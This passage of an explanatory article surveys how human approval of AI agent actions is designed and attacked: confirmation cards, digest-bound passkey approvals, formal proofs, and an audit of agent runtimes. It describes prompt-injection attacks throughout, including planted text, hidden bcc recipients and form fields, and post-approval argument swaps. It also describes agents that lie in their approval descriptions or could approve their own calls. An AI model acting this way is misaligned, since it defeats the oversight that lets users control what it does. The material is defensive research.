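Philosophers have argued over a similar question in medicine, where patients often misunderstand what their doctors tell them. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that successfully releases someone from a duty, and sets out three existing views of what it takes:

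- The patient must understand the procedure's nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, whatever the source of that knowledge.
- The doctor must disclose all of this and the patient must understand it.
- The doctor must disclose all of it, but the patient needs only a rudimentary grasp of the procedure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the patient doesn't take it.

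That last position suits approval prompts best, because an accurate display gives people an opportunity. But all of these views concern more information than the two definitions require, since a prompt can meet both without giving the action's purpose, its alternatives or the steps that led to it.

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The confirmation prompt can show the correct tool, file and recipient, and the agent can send exactly that email. All four of Weng's conditions can therefore hold even though the user had forbidden sending the raw rows.

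They tested several prompt designs on 80 volunteers. The 20 people who saw a conventional short description approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%). Another 20 saw the exact arguments and approved 52 of 120 (43.3%). This second group also scored higher on comprehension questions, with 67.9% compared with 57.1%. The groups were small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. People who still approved unsafe requests may have read the prompt correctly, because about two thirds of the unsafe requests were like the auditor's file, where the arguments alone don't reveal the problem.

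Dougherty's own view is more mixed than the three above. Part of it is that whoever seeks consent has a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to decide, and that consent resulting from a breach of that duty can be invalid. Of the properties on either list, flood resistance comes closest to this duty, because someone facing twenty prompts at once is in a poor position to decide even if every prompt is accurate.

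According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent is always to an act under some description, so if the description is false, the person agreed to something else. This gives some justification for Weng's term, Consent Integrity. Consent Integrity ensures that the description matches the act, which is necessary for valid consent but not sufficient. "Approval" is the more accurate word for what these systems secure. Kodathala and colleagues come close to drawing this distinction, since they separate proof that a user's device signed a digest from the stronger claim that the user saw the action.

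## How can a person be shown the action itself and not the agent's account of it?

Trusted code must write the confirmation prompt from the tool call for a user to see the action itself. The harness already has the tool call when it pauses to ask. Kodathala and colleagues call this kind of prompt a card. Their reference gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), produces a card for every action that its policy sends for approval, and they use the gateway to measure how much a card helps. Irshad and colleagues built a similar card for agents that work through a web browser, where the real action is harder to find.

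### The blind copy on two prompts

Consider again the agent that secretly adds a blind copy to a report for the user's boss. The outside address is in the tool call, in an argument named `bcc`. Kodathala and colleagues compare two prompts for this call, slightly simplified here:

| | Prompt written by the agent | Card built from the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Approval request | SEND to "boss@example.test", "collector@example.test" |
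| Warning | None | 2 recipients |
| Arguments | Not shown | `arg.to`: "boss@example.test"; `arg.bcc`: "collector@example.test"; `arg.subject`: "Weekly report"; `arg.body`: the text of the email |
| Agent's text | "Sending report.txt to boss@example.test with the subject 'Weekly report'" | The same sentence, in a box marked untrusted |

The agent's sentence matches the user's request exactly, so even a careful reader has no reason to object. The card shows the second address in its title, where readers can notice it without technical knowledge.

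The card also shows the session, the expiry time and the action's digest. Another line shows the origin of the request, such as a message from the user, which is labelled as reported by the agent and not verified by the gateway.

### Rules for writing the card

A compromised agent also chooses the text inside the tool call, so copying the call onto the screen would not be enough. The agent could fill a value with characters that rearrange the display, or give an argument a name that resembles one of the prompt's own labels. ASU's card follows six rules, most of which deal with this problem.

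The card puts quotation marks around text and shows the type of each value. Programs may act differently on the logical value true and the word "true", so the card has to show which one it is.

The card displays only characters from an approved list. It replaces invisible characters, and those that reverse the direction of surrounding text, with visible codes and adds a warning. In one test card, 3,000 blank characters separated the harmless part of a command from a part that downloaded and ran a program. The card collapsed the blanks into a marker showing how many there were, so the rest of the command was visible. The card also shortens very long values, with a warning line and a button to expand them.

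Argument names chosen by the agent have the prefix `arg.` and appear only in a section headed "Arguments". An argument named "Verified by client" therefore appears among the agent's other data and doesn't look like a statement from the gateway.

Every recipient, account, web address and file path counts as a target. The title lists all of them, including the blind-copied recipient, and ASU checks whether each one is new to the user.

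The card also flags any command that passes program text directly to an interpreter such as `bash` or `python`. The card can show the full program, but that doesn't make the program easier to understand. It collapses the agent's explanation by default and labels it untrusted.

ASU can list every recipient only if it can identify which arguments contain recipients. Each tool therefore has a closed schema that lists all its arguments and their types. The gateway refuses any call in which the agent adds an unlisted argument. A tool without a schema always requires approval, and its card carries a warning. Someone has to write these schemas correctly, as with the descriptors for hardware wallets. If a schema listed `bcc` as ordinary text, the address would presumably still appear among the arguments but not in the title.

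A value can also mislead even when its text is accurate. For example, a file can be a link to another file. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that in 2026, prompts in several coding tools named a harmless file while the agent wrote to a different one. ASU follows such links before it writes the card, but only if the gateway's own computer carries out the action.

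### Why different actions must give different cards

If an approval prompt reads "Pay the supplier?" regardless of the amount or the account, even a careful reader can't tell a payment of 10 from one of 10,000. Kodathala and colleagues produced this failure with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in a mode that forwards whatever text the tool's server writes. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced byte-identical requests, and both ran after an "accept" response. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode.

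Write $R$ for the code that turns an action into a card, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the canonical forms of two actions. The requirement is

$$\Delta_1 \neq \Delta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; R(\Delta_1) \neq R(\Delta_2)$$

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The property fails when a prompt leaves out a detail, because two actions that differ only in that detail give the same prompt. The agent's sentence about the email, for example, would be the same with or without the blind copy.

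A difference between two cards helps only if a person can see it. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a" in most fonts, so two web addresses can contain different characters and look the same on screen. ASU's visible codes address this case. Two long emails with the same opening are harder to tell apart, because their shortened versions look alike until the reader expands them. The cards would still differ in the digest at the bottom, but few readers would notice.

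Kodathala and colleagues check the requirement with a property test, a program that tries a rule on many generated examples. In their formal proofs, they assume that the requirement holds for all actions, which a test cannot establish.

### A card that an auditor can recompute

A card disappears once the person has answered, but a dispute may arise months later. If a company holds a valid signature for a transfer of $82,000 and the employee insists that the screen showed an invoice for $1, the signature alone can't settle the dispute.

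*Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing.

The proposal's main component is a deterministic renderer, code whose output depends only on the action. It must not use the clock, the computer's language settings, random numbers or any outside data. The Word file whose testimony changed on the 16th of the month would break this rule. Since the same action produces the same text on every computer, an auditor can rerun the renderer on the signed action and compare the result with the text on record, which would reveal a mismatch if the recorded card showed $1 for an action worth $82,000.

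A renderer can be deterministic, always producing the same card for the same action, without being injective, which requires different actions to produce different cards. If it printed "Approve this action?" every time, it would be deterministic, but the reader would learn nothing about the action. The draft's renderer reads a fixed list of fields, and the examples include the target, the amount and the currency but not a blind copy. A renderer that ignored the extra address would reproduce the same incomplete card for every auditor. Schrock therefore warns against guessing at fields the renderer doesn't model and against silently shortening values. If the renderer can't display a value safely, it must refuse to produce a card. A refusal interrupts the work, but the user knows that something went wrong.

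The draft adds a display attestation, in which the program that drew the screen signs a statement that it displayed this text for this action. An organization can refuse high-stakes approvals that lack this attestation.

A dishonest program can still sign the expected text and display something else. In Schrock's words, "a signature cannot attest to pixels". The July version, *Presentation Binding for Human-Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026), nevertheless claimed to remove the cheap, scalable and undetectable form of this attack. The September version withdraws that claim and states that a false display "can remain cheap and scalable". The correction seems right, because a dishonest app that can deceive one user this way can deceive all its users with little extra effort.

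Closing the gap requires a display that the dishonest program can't control. Schrock mentions Android Protected Confirmation, a feature on some phones that draws the prompt through a protected part of the device. An app can still attach extra data that the phone doesn't display, so whoever relies on the confirmation has to check the exact prompt text.

### Finding the real action on a web page

The email agent's tool call contains an address and a subject, but a browser agent's tool call may contain only an instruction to click element 12. The effect of the click depends on the page, and an attacker may have written that page, including the label on the button.

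Irshad and colleagues' Verifiable Action Card reconstructs the action immediately before the click. Trusted code in the browser inspects the button and the form it belongs to, and records four main facts:

- The destination is the site to which the form submits its data. If there is no form, the code uses the link's address or the current page's.
- The recipient is the value of a field with a name such as "to", "iban" or "payee", or any value that looks like an email address.
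- The amount is the value of a field with a name such as "amount", "price" or "total".
- The file is whatever the form would upload.

The code also reads hidden fields, which neither the user nor the agent can see. On one test page, a user asks the agent to submit a contact form with a name and a message. The agent fills in both and clicks "Submit" as instructed, but a hidden field sends a copy to an outsider. Better training could not prevent this, because the model made no mistake. The code finds the outsider's address in the form, so the address appears on the card.

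Next, the software compares these facts with the instruction the user typed. It marks the action as elevated risk if the recipient is an outside party not named in the instruction, if the amount isn't in the instruction, or if the user didn't ask to send or change anything. A request to summarize reviews, for example, gives no reason to submit an email address. For a recipient to count as named, the instruction must contain the full address or its domain, the part after the @. A matching first name isn't enough, because an attacker can create an address that begins with "sarah@".

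This comparison will often raise false alarms. Someone who types "pay my electricity bill" hasn't given an amount, so the rule would mark the correct payment as elevated risk. Hossain and colleagues leave the comparison to the user. Their screen quotes the user's original restriction word for word next to the pending action.

The browser draws the card in its own interface, where a page can't cover or restyle it, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button. For the "Save draft" button that really transfers 5,000 to a stranger, the card shows a transfer, the stranger's address and the amount, and labels these details as coming from the page. A routine action that matches the instruction needs only one tap. The browser checks the recipient and amount again as it sends the request.

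The published procedure stores only one recipient, and each matching field replaces the one before. If a web form contained both the boss's address and the blind-copy address, the card would show whichever came last. The procedure also treats quantities as amounts, so a form with a price of 20 followed by a quantity of 1 would yield an amount of 1. ASU's rule that the title must list every target would fix the problem with recipients.

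The procedure also recognizes consequential actions mainly by forms, submit buttons and keyboard shortcuts for sending. Many pages send data through their own scripts, and under the published rules, clicking a picture that triggers such a script would not bring up a card. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that the card can be no more accurate than the browser code's information about the action.

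### The trial of the browser card

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in a working browser with 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They report 293 trials across five language models, 248 of them with two of the models. A local server recorded what each page received, so the results did not depend on agents' claims to have finished a task. The trials covered four setups, including one that used the card but did not label web content as untrusted when passing it to the model.

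| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, web content not labeled for the model | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

With the card in place, the agents still attempted the harmful action in 76% of attack trials, so the drop to zero didn't come from the models behaving better. The card also had little effect on legitimate tasks, since agents without any prompt failed a similar share of them.

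No person took part in the trial, however, and simple rules stood in for the user. For the ordinary prompt, the rule approved every action unless the description contained "delete", "transfer", "wire", "withdraw" or "pay" and the user's instruction did not. For the card, the rule denied every action marked elevated risk and approved the rest. The zero therefore follows partly from the design, because the simulated user could not approve an attack once the software had marked it as elevated risk.

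The software caught every attack the agents attempted, so the result is useful evidence about the form reading, the comparison with the instruction and the final check, but not about whether anyone would read the card or obey it. A browser that blocked every elevated-risk action without displaying anything would have scored the same zero.

Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 72% and 0% to the card's accuracy, arguing that the simulated human was the same in both setups. But the simulated human followed a different rule in each setup, and only with the card did it receive a verdict on the risk and act on it. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of an accurate display and an automatic warning that the user always heeds. Real people may not always heed the warning, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often approved unsafe requests even when they saw the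 exact arguments.

The software also blocked none of the legitimate tasks, but the scenarios made this easy. The pages in these tasks either sent data to the same site with no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount given in the instruction. A request like the one about the electricity bill would have been a harder test of the rule.

### A trusted card and a reader who trusts the agent

Kodathala and colleagues also used simulated approvers, but they varied what the approver reads, so their results are more informative about when a card helps.

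They drew their attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is used to try to divert an agent from an ordinary task. Its tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. For each of 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, they replayed the tool calls that the task requires and inserted the attacker's calls before the last consequential one. In the main comparison, the agent lied by describing each of the attacker's calls as the call the user was expecting.

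The first simulated approver compares the whole prompt with the one that the task should have produced. Against this approver, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.54 (95% CI 0.42 to 0.65) when the agent wrote the prompt and 0.03 (95% CI 0.00 to 0.11) with ASU's card. The attacks that still succeeded with ASU all used actions that its policy allows without asking, such as fetching a web page in the Slack setting, so no card was shown for them.

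No real person is as thorough as this approver, and Kodathala and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. They also modeled a less careful reader who looks only at the most prominent fields and sometimes misses a difference. This reader misses one in five changes to the part of an email address before the @, and one in twenty plainly different hosts. In a separate set of scripted attacks, a false description fooled this reader every time when the agent wrote the prompt, and one time in ten when the reader saw the card. Kodathala and colleagues assumed the reader's error rates, so the one-in-ten result largely reflects their assumptions.

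Another simulated approver bases its decision on the agent's text whenever the prompt includes any. ASU's card made no difference for this approver because the card still contains the agent's explanation.

| Simulated approver, with a lying agent | Prompt written by the agent | Payee and amount only | Full card with the agent's text | Full card without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the prompt with the task | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
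| Trusts the agent's text | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Removing the agent's explanation reduced the rate for the trusting approver from 0.54 to 0.05. The label "untrusted" had no effect in this simulation because the approver was defined to ignore it, but some real people will heed it. Language models that read the same cards hardly changed their decisions when the explanation was removed.

Without the explanation, the tool call shows what the agent wants to do but not why, and someone who doesn't recognize an address may need the reason to decide. As a compromise, ASU folds the explanation away, so the reader sees the facts first and must choose to open the agent's text. The simulation didn't test this compromise, because the trusting approver reads the explanation anyway.

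### What a shorter card leaves out

A full card takes longer to read than a line with a payee and an amount. Kodathala and colleagues compared the two, using the reader who looks only at prominent fields and an agent that describes its actions honestly. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.20 with the shorter display and 0.06 with the full card. The difference came entirely from the display, since the shorter one omitted an email's subject and text as well as any extra recipient.

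The trusting approver did better with the shorter display (0.18) than with the full card (0.54) because the shorter display contained none of the agent's text. For that approver, the agent's false description did more harm than the missing details. The full card without the explanation was best, at 0.05.

### Whether the card needs its own device

ASU displays its card on the user's phone. To find out what the phone contributes, Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version that displayed the same card on the computer where the agent runs, without a signature. The two versions gave the same results in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 pairings of a scripted attack with a simulated approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option.

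The second device therefore added nothing measurable. In the experiments, the attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so nothing could alter a card shown there, and it was as trustworthy as one on the phone. A phone would make a difference if malware controlled the computer's screen and keyboard, and it also supplies the signature that outsiders can check. Kodathala and colleagues did not study whether people read more carefully on a separate device.

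The choice of device depends on what the agent can reach. If a coding agent runs in a sandbox and can't touch the window that draws the prompt, an approval card on the same screen may be enough. An agent that operates the whole desktop with a mouse and keyboard could click the approval button itself, so the confirmation needs to be on a device the agent can't control.

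## How is an approval tied to the one action that runs?

An accurate confirmation card describes an action as it stands when a person reads it, but the action runs later, sometimes by a second and sometimes by hours. Security engineers call these two moments the time of check and the time of use. If the action can change between them, a person may sensibly approve one action and a different one may run.

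Suppose an agent asks to pay Ana 20, the person approves an accurate card, and something then changes the amount to 2,000. This differs from one of Irshad and colleagues' test pages, where a "Pay $20" button submits 2,000. There the amount is wrong from the start, so an accurate card reveals it.

Conditions can also change between approval and execution, even when the action stays the same. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, gives the example of an agent that publishes a makeup quiz for one student. The approved request records the quiz, the student and the opening times. It also records that the student has made no attempts and that the quiz is still unpublished. The program checks these conditions again immediately before publishing, and if one no longer holds, it stops and prepares a new request. In the slides' sample code, an approval also expires after 15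 minutes, which limits the time in which conditions can change.

Someone has to work out which conditions matter for each kind of task. Keeping the action itself fixed is a more general problem, and its existing solutions look similar.

### A payment of 20 through ASU

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, ASU, is a useful example because they describe every step. The agent holds only a session token, which lets it submit requests. The gateway holds the credentials that actually move money. The payment to Ana goes through five steps:

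1. The agent sends its tool call. The gateway rewrites the call as an effect descriptor, the canonical record of the request, and computes its digest.
2. The gateway's policy can allow the call, deny it or require approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request. The agent never receives the card or the data that the phone will sign.
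3. The user opens the approval page on their phone, reads the card and unlocks the passkey, which signs a challenge.
4. The gateway checks the signature against the user's public key, checks that it came from the right website, and keeps it as a receipt.
5. The agent comes back with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the descriptor it stored in step 2.

Simplified, the descriptor might look like this:

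```
{
  "tool": "send_payment",
  "effect": "pay",
  "arguments": { "to": "Ana", "amount": 20, "currency": "EUR" },
  "user": "user-1",
  "session": "session-1",
  "expires": "14:30"
}
```

When someone logs in to a website with a passkey, the passkey signs a random challenge, which shows that its owner is present. ASU instead builds the challenge out of the action. With $\Delta$ for the descriptor and JCS for the canonical form that RFC 8785 defines, the digest $h$ and the challenge $c$ are

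$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta)), \qquad c = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(\{\text{tag},\, h,\, \text{id},\, n,\, g\}))$$

Here the tag is a fixed label, id identifies the request, $n$ is a random number that the gateway uses once, and $g$ is the digest of a standing grant if the user gave one. An ordinary passkey signature on $c$ therefore also commits the user to this payment.

The challenge keeps its parts in separate named fields because one signature could fit two different requests if the gateway simply joined the parts together. For example, identifier 12 with random number 345 would give 12345, and so would identifier 123 with random number 45.

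Now the amount changes from 20 to 2,000. If the agent returns with the identifier and the new amount, the digest no longer matches (the toy digest, which adds the letters of the payee's name to the amount, changes from 36 to 2,016), so the gateway reports the mismatch and pays nothing. If the agent returns with only the identifier, the gateway pays the 20 it has on record.

Step 5 also has to be atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between checking that an approval is unused and marking it as used. Otherwise two copies of the agent's request could arrive together, both could pass the check, and Ana would receive 40.

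When a different system has to carry out the action, ASU can issue a short-lived token that contains the digest, the system it is for, an expiry time and a one-time number. The receiving system must compare the digest with the payment and reject the token if it has seen the number before, so part of the guarantee depends on that system's code.

On a laptop, preparing an approval request took a median of 3.5 milliseconds, and verifying the passkey response took a median of 3.4 milliseconds. These times exclude network delay and the time the person took to respond.

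Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with two looser kinds of approval. In one, the user approved the whole run or session with a passkey, and in the other, the user supplied a one-time code. Changing the arguments or redirecting a file link after approval succeeded in every trial against both. Reusing an approval succeeded every time against the session approval. All of these attempts failed against ASU. The paper acknowledges that these results are expected from the designs. They mainly confirm that the implementation works as intended.

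### What makes a canonical form hard

If a canonical form gives equal actions different digests, the system refuses a payment the user approved, which is annoying but safe. The more serious failure is giving different actions the same digest, because an approval for one then covers the other.

Numbers easily cause the first problem. Python writes 20.0 as `20.0`, while RFC 8785 requires `20`. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) presents as an open-source project for enforcing policy on agents at run time, uses Python's form for numbers with a decimal point. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would have a different digest in a verifier written in another language. The verifier would refuse those three, so the mismatch is a compatibility problem and doesn't let an action bypass approval.

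Some payment systems count in cents, so 20.00 is correctly written as 2,000. A digest can't show which unit an amount uses, so the tool's schema has to specify it. ASU also accepts at most one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together, so one figure can't offset another in the policy check.

A file can have several names, and a relative path can refer to different files depending on the current folder. ASU converts each path to a full path, and where it can follow a link, the digest covers the file the link led to.

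ASU reduces a web address to its protocol, host, port and path. Taken literally, this rule drops the query, the part after the question mark, which often carries data. A gateway that executes its stored version would presumably omit the query, so some legitimate calls would fail. The risk would be greater in a separate system that applied the same rule when checking a token, because it could not distinguish two requests that differ only in the query.

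Shell commands go into the descriptor as a list of separate arguments, which makes clear where each argument begins and ends. ASU refuses unlisted arguments. Including them in the digest instead would guarantee only that they had not changed, and nobody would know what they did.

When the receiver checks a signature immediately, the sender can avoid much of this trouble by signing the exact bytes it sends. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online purchases, does this for ordinary requests. But it requires RFC 8785 for signed records of a user's consent, because those records pass through several systems and may need to be verified months later.

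### Why the gateway should run its own copy

A gateway could save space by keeping only the digest. When the agent sent the payment again, the gateway would compute the digest of this new copy and execute the copy if its digest matched the stored one.

This works only if the code that computes the digest and the code that makes the payment interpret the new request the same way. If they parse an unusual value differently, the first may read it as 20 and the second as 2,000, so the digests match but the system pays the wrong amount.

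Executing the stored copy avoids this risk, because nothing the agent sends after the approval runs. ASU still compares resubmitted arguments, but a mismatch can only cause a refusal. The store must then be protected, since anyone who could edit the saved payment could change what runs. ASU keeps it on the gateway's computer, which Kodathala and colleagues assume the attacker cannot access. For more protection, a gateway could also recompute the digest of the stored copy just before execution and compare it with the one the user signed.

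### What a browser can check as the request leaves

A browser can't easily hold its own copy of an action, because the web page assembles the request and can alter it until it is sent. Irshad and colleagues therefore put a check at dispatch, the point where the request leaves the browser. When the user approves the Verifiable Action Card, the browser records the recipient and the amount. At dispatch it reads both values again and, if either has changed, stops the request and shows a new card.

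While the confirmation card was open, one test page showed the payee the user had named, then switched to a different one as the form was submitted. The swap succeeded with no prompt and with an ordinary prompt. The browser stopped it when both the card and the check at dispatch were in place.

Comparing the recipient and amount covers the two facts that European law singles out for payments, but it doesn't tie the rest of the request to the approval. A page could keep the approved recipient and change the text of a message, the attached file or the site that receives the data. Elsewhere in their paper, Irshad and colleagues also list the kind of action and the destination among the checked fields. Checking these would close part of the gap, but neither list includes the message text or the attached file. The paper leaves systematic tests with changing pages to future work.

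The comparison also ignores formatting. For recipients, it disregards spaces and capitalization, and for amounts, it compares the digits. If that means discarding everything except digits, 20.00 and 2000 would match, and the change from 20 to 2,000 could pass the check. The published description is too brief to tell whether the software makes this mistake.

Binding every field would be harder in a browser than in a gateway. Web pages routinely add session codes and timestamps when they submit a form, so an exact comparison would block many legitimate requests. ASU avoids this problem because the gateway makes the request itself.

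### What the formal proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues also analyzed ASU with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. The analyst describes the protocol as a set of rules and states each desired property as a lemma. Tamarin tries either to prove the lemma for any number of sessions or to find an attack that violates it. In this model the attacker is the agent, which chooses every tool call and explanation, sees all the gateway's replies and all signatures, and can send the gateway any message.

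All 53 lemmas gave the expected result, but not all of them are security guarantees. Some describe deliberately weakened systems, where the expected result is an attack. Others confirm only that the protocol can run from start to finish. These are necessary because a gateway that never executed anything would satisfy the requirement not to execute unapproved payments.

For the full design, Tamarin proved that the gateway executes an action under an approval only if the user approved that action beforehand, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved non-repudiation. The limit of one execution holds without special assumptions, but the other results depend on one or more of three assumptions. Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of removing each assumption in turn.

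| Hypothesis removed | Attack that Tamarin found | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted part of the card | The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as 5 to Alice, and the person believes it | The signature still covers the real payment |
| Only the owner can register a user's first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey for a user who has none, then approves its own calls | Each approval still works only once |
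| The approval page shows the same action that it sends for signing | The page displays one action and obtains a signature for another | The signature shows what the device signed, but not what the person saw |

The weakened designs broke different properties. When one approval covered a whole session, the single-use lemma still held, but both lemmas about binding failed. When the agent wrote the confirmation card, the signature covered the right action, but the person had agreed to something else. Removing the step that marks an approval as used broke only single use.

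These proofs cover only the protocol. The model assumes that different actions produce different cards and digests, so Tamarin would miss a mistake in handling a path or a number. It would also miss a bug in the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python. Ordinary tests have to catch these errors.

### Ten agent runtimes

Many developers use the approval feature of their agent framework, or runtime, instead of building a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues examined this feature in ten runtimes. They ran test programs against nine, replacing the language model with a simple stand-in so that the model's decisions could not affect the results. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they read the released code. The audit doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

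Each runtime's grade for binding depended on who could change an action after the approval. Changes by the approver didn't count, since editing a request before allowing it is legitimate. A runtime failed if another party with ordinary access to the resume function, the stored history or later processing steps could change what ran. It passed in part if only someone able to write to its stored data could do so, and passed fully if neither kind of party could.

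They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed.

| Mechanism and version | Does the approved action stay fixed? | Does an approval work only once? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Yes | Not after a rollback |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Yes | Yes |
| Model Context Protocol Python SDK 2.3.0 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | In part | Not after a rollback |
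| LangGraph 1.2.15 | No | Not after a rollback |
| Agno 3.1.3 | No | Not after a rollback |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | No | Not after a rollback |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before a tool call | No (low severity) | Yes |

When a saved run resumes, LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments it contains, and Pydantic AI takes them from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, one piece of code can approve the arguments and a later one can change them. If a payment amount changes to 2,000 after approval, the runtime pays 2,000. OpenAI's kit ties the approval to the canonical arguments of one call and rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ from those approved.

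Rollback is a problem for five of the mechanisms. Software often saves copies of a run so that it can return to an earlier point, for example after a crash. If the only record that an approval has been used is inside the run, restoring an older copy makes the approval look unused, and the approved action, such as a payment, can happen twice. The record has to be stored where a rollback doesn't change it. AutoGen and CrewAI avoid the problem by asking for approval again on every call.

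Newer versions don't always fix these problems. An earlier paper by Adithyan Arun Kumar reported substitution after approval in Agno's releases up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest they measured, and the substitution worked on all three. Version 3.1.3 did stop a repeated call from executing a second time, which the 3.0 releases allowed, but a rollback still made a second execution possible.

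Judging by their programming interfaces, none of the runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could verify. They store an approval as an unsigned flag, so anyone who can write to the database can create an approval. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft without official standing, proposes signatures that each cover one exact action and are made with keys that approvers hold themselves.

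Developers can also build the right check but put it in the wrong place. *ADR-132* (2026), from the content management project TYPO3, records two defects in the project's approval code. On one screen, a digest tied the approval to what the user had reviewed, but another screen offered the same approval without supplying a digest. The software could also carry out a destructive action after failing to save who had approved it. The code that releases the action should check both the digest and that the approver was saved, because every screen has to use that code.

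### Payments, Microsoft's toolkit and the Model Context Protocol

Of three published designs for tying an approval to an action, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specifies the most in advance, partly because it covers only payments. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs the checkout, a record of the goods and the price. The user then reviews the purchase on a Trusted Surface, a screen whose software must not use a language model. Approving it produces two signed mandates, one for the merchant and one for those who handle the payment, and both depend on the digest of the merchant's checkout. If the price later changes from 20 to 2,000, the digest no longer matches and the merchant must reject the purchase. Ordinary code has to make this check, even if the merchant uses a language model for everything else.

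AP2's reference software rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to alter payees and amounts. The weaknesses they found were in parts each company has to complete. The sample card displays a name chosen by the merchant, while the mandate binds the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look the same on the card. A total budget limits spending only if the company stores past spending and adds it up.

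AP2 also has a mode in which the user signs a mandate in advance that sets limits, and the agent later signs the purchase. The specification forbids the agent to use one mandate for several purchases, but relies on the agent to follow this rule while also treating it as a potential attacker.

Microsoft's design, which the Agent Governance Toolkit implements, covers actions of any kind. Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest outside design they tested. The design's digest covers the complete action, so adding a recipient or changing an amount after approval makes the system refuse it. Each approval works only once, and a language model's opinion can't replace a human's decision. The design leaves the card and the choice of device to the company that installs it. It also lacks a signature from the approver, so an outsider has less evidence to check than with AP2 or ASU.

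The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a tool's server send the user questions, including yes-or-no confirmations. Developers use it for approvals, and a new version of the standard changed how the user's answer is sent.

In the older version of the Model Context Protocol, which Kodathala and colleagues cite, the server kept the call open while it waited for an answer. They gave the protocol's Python kit a pass on binding because the arguments stayed on the server. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this arrangement. The server now replies that it needs an answer and may keep no record of the call. The client, the program on the user's side, collects the answer and sends the whole call again, including the amount. It also returns a token containing the server's notes, which it is supposed to leave unchanged.

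The payment of 20 therefore makes a second trip through software that the server doesn't control, and the old reason for passing no longer applies. The specification requires a server to treat the returned token as if an attacker had written it, and to protect it against changes if it affects what the server allows. The server should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the main arguments in the token. In a technical standard, "should" marks a strong recommendation that an implementer may have reasons to ignore, so a server can comply and still accept a "yes" to 20 as permission for 2,000. The specification warns that even these measures don't make an approval single-use, and leaves servers that need this to enforce it themselves.

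In an example in the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the server shows the prompt "Delete 3 files?" without naming the files. The list of files is in the token, in an encoding that anyone can read and rewrite. The example is only an illustration, but if a real server copied it, the user would approve only the number of files, and the client could choose which ones to delete.

The official Python kit is stricter than the standard. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the kit's main server component encrypts the token by default, ties it to the tool and a digest of the arguments, and sets it to expire, normally after ten minutes. A call that returned with an argument changed to 2,000 would therefore fail. If the developer uses the kit's built-in way of asking, each answer is also tied to the exact wording of the question. The kit ties the token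 to the user only if it knows who the user is, and its low-level server component has none of these protections unless the developer adds them.

Even a perfectly sealed token shows only which question the server asked. The client supplies the answer, and in the documentation's sample code a short function returns "accept" without asking anyone. An agent that controlled the client could do the same. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) therefore provides a mode for credentials, payments and other sensitive matters that sends the user to a web page outside the client. In this mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server must confirm that the right person opened it and what that person did there.

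## Why can an approved command do things its text does not say?

Commands often start other programs, and the instructions for those programs may be in files not mentioned in the approval. A digest can therefore guarantee that the text of an approved command is unchanged when it runs, but not what the command will do.

Wang gives an example with no attacker and no misbehaving model. A developer uses git, which records a project's history as a series of commits. A commit normally includes only the changes someone has selected for it. The developer allows the agent to run exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, where "wip" labels the commit as work in progress. But the project contains a hook, a script that git runs before every commit, and this hook selects all changed files. When the agent runs the approved command, the commit also includes an edit to scratch notes that the developer had meant to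 leave out.

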